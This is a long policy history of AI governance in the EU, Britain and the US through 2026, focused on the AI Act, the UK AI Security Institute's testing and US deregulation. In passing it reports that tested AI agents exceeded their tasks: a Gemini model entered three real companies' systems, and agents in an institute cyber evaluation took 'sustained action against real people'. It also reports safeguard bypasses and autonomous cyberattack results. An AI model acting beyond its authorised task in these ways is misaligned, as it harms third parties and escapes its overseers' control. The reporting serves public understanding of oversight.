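As with Article 9, the main weakness is that each company decides for itself which risks are acceptable, so even a reckless company could follow the process. But the AI Office sees reports from all the signatories, without commercial redactions, and can notice when one company accepts a risk that its rivals do not.

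By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list either.

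Companies that refuse to sign are still bound by the law. Meta, which refused, has all the duties for any model above the threshold that it offers in the EU, and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The advantage of signing is a more predictable relationship with the regulator. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

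### Fines and the AI Office

The Act sets maximum fines according to the breach. A company that uses a prohibited system can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most breaches of the high-risk and transparency rules, the limit is €15 million or 3%. For misleading a regulator, it is €7.5 million or 1%. For small companies, the lower of the two figures applies. National authorities enforce most of these rules.

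The Commission itself can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Under Biden's order, a company that refused to report could have paid at most $10,000. Article 101 has no lower cap for small companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three quarters of that amount. In practice, the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, and the Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them.

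The AI Office, which the Commission set up in early 2024, supervises general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model by accessing it directly, and require the developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

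Developers don't need the Office's approval before releasing a model, so the Office's influence depends on how quickly it can read reports and run tests. The experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted its AI safety unit to have 100 people, with much faster hiring and higher pay. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before the enforcement powers began.

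### What the classes miss

A list of uses is easier to apply than a general test of risk. The maker of a hiring program can look up recruitment on the list, whereas people could have disagreed about which of Germany's five levels applied. But a harmful use may be missing from the list. Annex III does not cover the shop program that uses personal data to charge some customers more, and the White Paper's proposal would not have covered it either. Consumer law requires an online shop to disclose such pricing, but nobody has to test the program for unfairness.

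General chatbots create another difficulty. If a recruiter at a chain of shops pastes 1,000 applications into one and asks for the best 50, the chain has probably turned a general tool into a high-risk system. The Act then treats the chain as the system's maker, which must meet all the documentation and assessment duties. This formally closes a loophole, but few shop managers will know that their company has taken on these duties, and a regulator would have trouble finding out that the chatbot was used this way.

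Models that a developer never releases are a harder case, because most of the duties depend on placing a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as work essential to a service for customers. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies therefore cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the law. The least clear case is a model used only for research before release, which can still do damage. In September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). A law modelled on product safety is poorly suited to this kind of accident, because the harm occurred before the model became a product.

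The Act includes a way to update its lists as they become outdated. The Commission has to review Annex III every year, according to the European Commission (2025), and can add uses by a delegated act, a faster kind of rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. But it can add a use only within the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It could add a new kind of employee monitoring, for example. Shop pricing does not obviously belong to any of the areas, so adding it would probably require a full amendment of the Act.

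The 10^25 threshold is going out of date faster than the list. By the previous section's arithmetic, a training run of that size cost about $14 million at 2024 prices, which many companies can afford. The safety chapter's drafters had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In July 2025 they warned that the threshold might soon cover many models besides the most advanced, citing estimates of hundreds within a few years. A regulator with a few dozen evaluators would then have to divide its time among many ordinary models.

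The threshold can also miss dangerous models. The Act has no equivalent of the lower American threshold for models trained on biological data. A specialized protein model may not count as general-purpose, in which case the Commission cannot designate it as a systemic risk, however capable it is.

For general-purpose models, the Commission can change the training-compute threshold by delegated act, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The drafters also suggested deciding developers' challenges quickly and basing thresholds on what a model can do. A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on the strongest models, but some developers would no longer have to test and report. The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in November 2026.

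## Britain's government testing of advanced AI, 2021 to 2026

Britain left the EU in January 2020, so the AI Act binds British companies only in their dealings with the EU. Successive British governments chose not to write a general AI law. They left everyday uses of AI to existing regulators and, from 2023, hired scientists to test the most capable models. Britain now has one of the world's largest government teams of AI testers, but the team depends on companies to provide their models and cannot stop a release.

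### A long-term risk and five principles

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) was a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower". Most of it dealt with skills, research, data and the spread of AI through the economy, much like other European strategies of the time. But the government also wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that matches people at most tasks but pursues goals they do not share. The White House had considered a similar possibility in 2016 and decided it should have little effect on policy.

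Britain's 2021 AI strategy did little more than acknowledge the risk from advanced AI, and it required nothing from developers. The government asked the Office for AI, a policy unit, to coordinate assessments of long-term safety across departments, which included checking the government's own technical expertise. Checking that expertise was a good place to start, since very few officials could have tested a large model at the time.

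In March 2023 the government published a White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, with five principles:

1. Safety, security and robustness
2. Appropriate transparency and explainability
3. Fairness
4. Accountability and governance
5. Contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision

Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields with the powers they already had. The government planned to require regulators by law to take them into account, but never did. In February 2024 it offered regulators £10 million to build their expertise and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April.

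The biased hiring program from earlier sections would face no AI-specific rules in Britain, and its maker could sell it without testing or registering it. However, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination whether or not software is involved. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can also find such faults, but only if it chooses to investigate how the program uses applicants' data. In November 2024 it published the results of its audits of several makers of AI recruitment tools, which found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. The office made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted fully or in part.

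General-purpose models fit this system badly. One regulator can examine a chatbot sold as a medical device, and another can examine one that gives investment advice, but neither is responsible for the model that both chatbots run on.

### Bletchley, Seoul and the new institute

In April 2023, a few weeks after the White Paper, the government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had just warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to build "God-like" AI. By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Hogarth was recruiting researchers from companies and universities to test models within government.

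Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited governments and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before the summit, the UK government published a paper on frontier AI that set out five scenarios for 2030. The paper said AI agents would need better accuracy, planning and memory before they could do more than basic tasks without human oversight.

The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognized that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own risk-based policies, and cooperate on research. The declaration also called for more openness from developers and better testing tools. It set no deadlines or minimum standards, so a country could do very little and still comply. The summit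 led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and to further summits.

Sunak also turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Its mission, as quoted in IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, was to minimize "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

Several leading companies agreed at Bletchley that governments should test their models before release. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that some of them had still not given the institute pre-release access.

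Britain and South Korea obtained more specific promises at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework setting out the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and how it would keep them below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so.

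Each company set its own limits, and nobody had the power to enforce them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept its promises, and no public body was responsible for deciding who was right.

The Seoul summit also led to an international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies, many of which had British help, in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Several of these bodies use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. Sharing software is valuable because scores depend heavily on how staff run a test, as the joint British and American results of late 2024 showed.

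### How the institute works

The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, is a directorate of the science department. It has no statutory basis, so ministers could shrink or close it without a parliamentary vote. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

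The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement did not specify the institute's share.

For a pre-release test, a company gives the institute's staff access to a new model, sometimes in a version without its safeguards. The staff test whether the model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how much it can do without supervision. They also try to get past its safeguards, and study behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, such as a model copying itself. In other work, the institute studies effects on society, including how well chatbots persuade people. The institute gives its findings to the company, which decides what to fix and when to release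 the model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the testers got past the safeguards of every model they tried, but the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A company can use such a figure to judge whether its new protections are working.

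The institute publishes summaries of many evaluations but leaves out details that could help an attacker. The omission is sensible, but it means outsiders often cannot check the results.

### Growth first, and a new name

In January 2025, Keir Starmer's government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organize the Bletchley summit. Most of its 50 recommendations were about building and using AI. They included a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030 and zones where data centres could get planning permission and electricity sooner.

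Safety took up a small part of the plan. Clifford wanted the government to keep supporting and expanding the institute, to pay for AI expertise at regulators, and to help companies that check AI products. He also wanted regulators to report each year on how they had enabled growth through AI, but did not ask them to report on the harm they had prevented. Starmer accepted the plan in full. It put development first without cutting the testing budget to pay for it, which is easier when testing is voluntary and delays few products.

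A month later, on 14 February, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would work on criminal misuse. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

He was largely right about the research. The institute kept studying loss of control, which is a safety problem rather than a security one, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. But the change confirmed that the institute would not deal with problems such as bias in hiring programs.

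### Simulated break-ins

Some of the institute's clearest results come from its cyber tests, the simplest of which are short challenges where a model has to find and exploit a software weakness. In spring 2026 the institute compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 95 of these challenges. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on the hardest ones and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

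A harder test is the cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The institute's range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that a different company's model had also succeeded, so the advance was not limited to one model family.

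By December the institute had built a much harder range, Zero Energy, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no weakness planted for the model to find. The run counts below come from that report, from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* and from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

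| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
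| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could be luck, because the number of attempts was small. Two equally able models would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts roughly a quarter of the time. The December result is much stronger evidence. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

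The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, an attacker could afford to fail many times. Three years earlier, the government's paper for the Bletchley summit had described agents that could do more than basic tasks on their own as a future development.

The test conditions favoured the models because the institute switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target, and the public versions of the models should refuse to attack it. The test therefore measures what the models could do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole a copy. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*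 (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately. The advice was reasonable despite these caveats, since open models without effective safeguards tend to catch up within months.

Testing can also do harm. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken "sustained action against real people" beyond their task. Staff had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, redesigned its tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute deserves credit for disclosing the accident, but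 no outside inspector was responsible for deciding when it was safe to restart.

### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior US official told *Politico* this was "because they're American companies" and the aim was to secure American systems first. Stan reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, offering it only to a group of US organizations. Mythos 5.1 was the second Anthropic model in a month that the institute did not receive, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

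The White House soon reversed its position. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news abroad. On 12 October the British government said that the institute was testing the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the gap at 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

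They have a strong case, because the institute lost access at a foreign government's request, though it had done nothing wrong, and British ministers had no legal means of getting it back. A company could also withdraw access on its own, for instance after an embarrassing result. Fear of this might lead the institute to soften what it publishes, though no evidence has emerged that it has done so.

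Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that the institute gets more through cooperation than it would through a law. Companies give it access to unreleased models, switch off safeguards and explain how their systems work. A company acting under compulsion might hand over only the minimum, late and through its lawyers. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but it has few people to examine it. Companies also have a reason to keep working with the institute, because its skilled testers find faults that they would rather fix before release.

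Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue instead that the institute should depend less on early access. They suggest work that does not require an unreleased American model: helping British firms become trusted testers of AI products, studying how to verify developers' claims, and working on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

The institute can also test open models without asking permission, because anyone can download them. It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the institute lost all access to closed models, it could therefore still measure similar abilities, but only several months later, when they were already available in models anyone could download.

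Voluntary testing has worked well for learning what models can do, but it would be a poor way to stop a dangerous release, because the company with the most to lose from a test also has the strongest reason to refuse it.

### The law that has not arrived

In February 2024, before Labour took office, Kyle said that a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share their test results, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The party's manifesto that summer promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, said the government would seek to establish suitable legislation, but no bill followed.

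The promised AI legislation had gone from the government's programme by May 2026, when the King's Speech listed 37 bills but no standalone AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). One of the 37, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would temporarily relax existing rules so that companies could try out new products, including AI (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) thought the government was addressing AI through reforms of particular sectors instead of a separate law.

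Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has spoken about the risks much more urgently. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He had asked the institute's directors to publish their advice to him. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

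Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would have four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check their work; and AI serves the public good. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, but did not announce a bill on frontier models. The AI Security Institute is drafting standards for the agreement, and in October it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

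The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes closest to creating a new legal duty. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require organizations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October ministers said they would explore whether the bill and related rules could also address AI systems that evade human oversight and the reporting of near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems they could not adequately control.

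The bill's main duties would fall on hospitals, utilities and data centres, not on the companies that train AI models. In early December 2026 a developer could still refuse to let the institute test a new model, or could release a model after a bad test result, without breaking any British law on AI.

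## The US turn to development first, January 2025 to May 2026

On the day he returned to office, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which included a reporting duty for developers of the largest models. He said his purpose was to undo policies on diversity, the border and climate, and gave no reason specific to AI (Federal Register, 2025).

Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He called existing AI policies "barriers to American AI innovation" and wanted systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order uses the word "safe" only once, in the title of the order he had revoked.

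Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy. Until those changes were made, agencies were to grant every exemption the old rules allowed. Trump gave the White House budget office (OMB) 60 days to revise its rules on agencies' own AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

### What fell and what survived

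The reporting duty ended with the order because no other rule imposed it. The Commerce Department had not finished its permanent rules on quarterly reports and on foreign customers of American cloud companies. xAI's Grok 3, released four weeks after the revocation, was probably the first model to exceed the order's general compute threshold.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework remained in place. Congress had required it by statute, and because it was voluntary, companies had little to object to. The testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had made with the US testing centre in August 2024 did not depend on Biden's order either, and the companies had their own reasons to continue them. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the centre's staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product.

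The rules on agencies' own AI stayed in force in revised form, partly because they were also based on statute and on an order from Trump's first term. Trump put all of Biden's national security memoranda under review, including the October 2024 memorandum on AI.

### New rules for the government's own AI

OMB issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes", according to the White House (2025). The memorandum still kept most of the safeguards in M-24-10, which it replaced.

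| | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Two classes, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | One class, "high-impact" |
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Independent review | Required | Required |
| Later reviews | At least once a year, with new tests | On a schedule the agency sets |
| Unequal accuracy between groups | Measure it and correct harmful gaps | Document effects on civil rights and plan a response |
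| Notice of a decision against someone | Required | Not required |
| Human review or appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and approved |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. If a Veterans Affairs hospital used the triage program from the earlier example, the program would almost certainly qualify, because OMB presumes that assessing patients' risks is high-impact. The department would still have to test the program and have someone from outside the project review it. But the department would no longer have to compare results for men and women, so it could fail to notice that the program missed more heart attacks in women than in men.

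The ACLU, a civil liberties group, welcomed the safeguards that remained but objected to the loss of notice. The objection is sound, because people are less likely to challenge an automated decision if nobody tells them a machine was involved. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found the continuity more striking than the change, though it noted that election infrastructure was no longer on the list of sensitive uses.

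The new memorandum requires a named official to sign for the risk of each high-impact system, which makes someone answerable. But OMB also told agencies to delegate such decisions to the lowest appropriate level, where an official may find it harder to refuse a senior colleague's project. The exemption for pilots is also a weakness, because a pilot can injure a patient as easily as a finished service can. The legal test for a waiver has the same wording in both memoranda, although Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, criticizes the waivers as more permissive than before.

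Agencies' compliance was uneven. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what reporters learned from 28 agencies after the April 2026 deadline:

- Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance records for 90 high-impact systems in use, and had retired or pulled back four others.
- NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.
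- The Department of Energy reclassified two systems, including Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements.
- Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had published no update.

The reclassification of an office assistant may well be correct, since few agencies would base a decision about someone's rights on it. Homeland Security's lack of disclosure is more troubling, because the public could not tell whether anyone had completed the required checks on Mobile Fortify, a high-impact app its agents use to identify people from photographs of their faces.

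### The testing centre's new name and narrower task

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and said that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute had no power to regulate.

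The centre remained within NIST and would keep doing much of the same work, including making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for dangerous abilities. Lutnick added the job of assessing foreign AI systems, including checking them for hidden "backdoors" that could let an outsider control them. He also asked the centre to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

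Lutnick narrowed the range of risks, telling the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's October 2024 memorandum had also asked it to test for malicious behaviour that a model carries out on its own, but Lutnick mentioned covert malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems. As with NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, this focus can miss new dangers. One is loss of control, which a developer could easily overlook in its own model.

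MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Both descriptions fit, because the staff kept their most important tests but had no instructions to keep looking for the less familiar dangers.

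### The three pillars of the Action Plan

The White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. The plan's first pillar, accelerating innovation, includes a search for federal rules that hinder AI, a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and orders, and support for models that anyone can download and for a "try-first" culture in American industry.

The second pillar covers infrastructure, with faster environmental permits for data centres, a larger electricity grid and more chip factories. Under the third, on diplomacy and security, the White House wanted to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, and to tighten export controls on rivals. Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, on "woke AI" in government, data centre permits and AI exports, as Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) explains.

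The first pillar of America's AI Action Plan opens with the reasons for putting development first: Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". "Foreshadowed" is a fair word, since the order had required reports from only a few very large companies, and the complaint was mainly about the rules that might have followed.

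The plan still contains a substantial list of safety and security measures:

- **Research.** DARPA, the military research agency, would lead a programme on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its results), control, and robustness against attack. University researchers would take part in an organized search for faults in AI systems.
- **Evaluation.** NIST would publish guidance to help agencies test AI systems. The testing centre would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year, and the government would pay for sites to try out systems in realistic settings.
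- **National security tests.** The centre would work with developers to test frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would also examine foreign models.
- **Biosecurity.** Any institution with federal research money would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the sequence and the customer. The government would enforce this and no longer rely on suppliers' own assurances.
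- **Incident response.** Federal cybersecurity teams would add AI failures to their emergency procedures, and a new centre would share warnings about AI threats with operators of critical infrastructure.

The DNA measure is the strongest on the list. Biden had also tied research funding to screening, but the new plan added enforcement. The research programme goes well beyond anything in the 2016 research plan because it assigns an agency to work on control. ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, praised six areas of the new plan for increasing oversight and reducing risk.

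### Did the plan drop safety?

The White House kept safety as a subject for government research and testing, mostly where it affected national security. It admitted that developers often cannot explain a model's output and that this makes advanced AI hard to use "where lives are at stake", with defence and national security as its main examples. A commission chaired by Eric Schmidt had made a similar argument in 2021.

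It dropped much of the concern with harm to society. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. A company could still use the framework to check whether a hiring program treats women unfairly, but the government no longer encouraged such checks.

The plan also placed no safety duty on the companies that build frontier models. Under Biden's order, developers had to tell the Commerce Department if their tests showed that a new model could help someone make a pathogen. Under the Action Plan, the government would learn this only if the developer volunteered the result or let the centre test the model. The plan's clearest condition on these companies was that the government would buy language models only from developers that kept them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

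Before the plan came out, the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) predicted that Trump would attack diversity rules but keep engineering safeguards, making his framework similar to Biden's. The prediction was broadly right about the government's own AI but wrong about frontier developers. Vice President JD Vance had already told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

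In response to this thinking, the Stimson Center argued that American leadership depends on public trust, and that an accident caused by haste could turn people against the whole industry. The White House partly agreed. Its Action Plan listed distrust and a lack of "clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the reasons hospitals and other large organizations were slow to adopt AI. The plan proposed voluntary national standards as a remedy. These may satisfy a hospital choosing a scan-reading program, but they do less for people harmed by a system they never chose.

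### The failed moratorium

State laws became the main legal constraint on AI developers because few federal duties remained. The administration and its allies in Congress therefore sought to override state laws with federal law, known as pre-emption.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Two White House advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, supported the moratorium, as did Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that a Senate committee tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding.

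Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and think tanks on the left and right as opponents. Some Republican senators feared more deepfakes, lost jobs and an attack on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium, said Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws".

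Ted Cruz, a Republican supporter of the moratorium, negotiated a compromise that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some laws. The deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Inside Privacy noted that only Thom Tillis voted no. Even Cruz voted to remove it, so the margin exaggerates the Senate's hostility to pre-emption. A later attempt to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill failed in early December.

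### The California and New York laws

Two new state laws dealt directly with frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and its requirements are due to take effect in January 2027.

The main duties in both states apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents, generally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Fines can reach $1 million in California and, for repeated breaches, $3 million in New York. Neither state requires approval before a release. The two laws restored part of the duty that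 Trump had revoked, with the same compute threshold, and added duties to publish.

### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it, he argued that companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" in a race with adversaries. He wanted one "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", which he said were hardest on start-ups. He also claimed that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

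An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump used indirect pressure:

1. The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
3. States on that list would lose access to certain federal broadband money, and agencies would consider similar conditions on other grants.
4. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
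5. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".
6. Trump's advisers would draft a law for Congress.

The fourth step came closest to a safety measure, because a national reporting standard could have replaced the state duties with equivalent ones. But the commission regulates communications, and Congress had never given it clear authority over AI models. The court challenges were also difficult. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales even though most of its costs fell on farmers outside the state, which makes it harder to defeat a state law merely because it affects companies across the country.

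Trump's argument about start-ups has some merit. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force in July 2025 and nearly 1,000 more proposals, and a small company cannot afford a lawyer for each state. But the argument is weak against the California and New York laws, because their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Whether the Colorado complaint is valid also depends on the case. If a hiring program has learned from biased decisions to score women too low, correcting the scores makes it more accurate. But requiring equal results could make a model less accurate where groups differ in what it measures.

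### The framework of March 2026

The White House (2026) sent Congress its legislative recommendations on 20 March. Its Action Plan eight months earlier had said that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Now the White House wrote that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", arguing that development is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security. It also wrote that states should not penalize developers when someone else uses their models to break the law.

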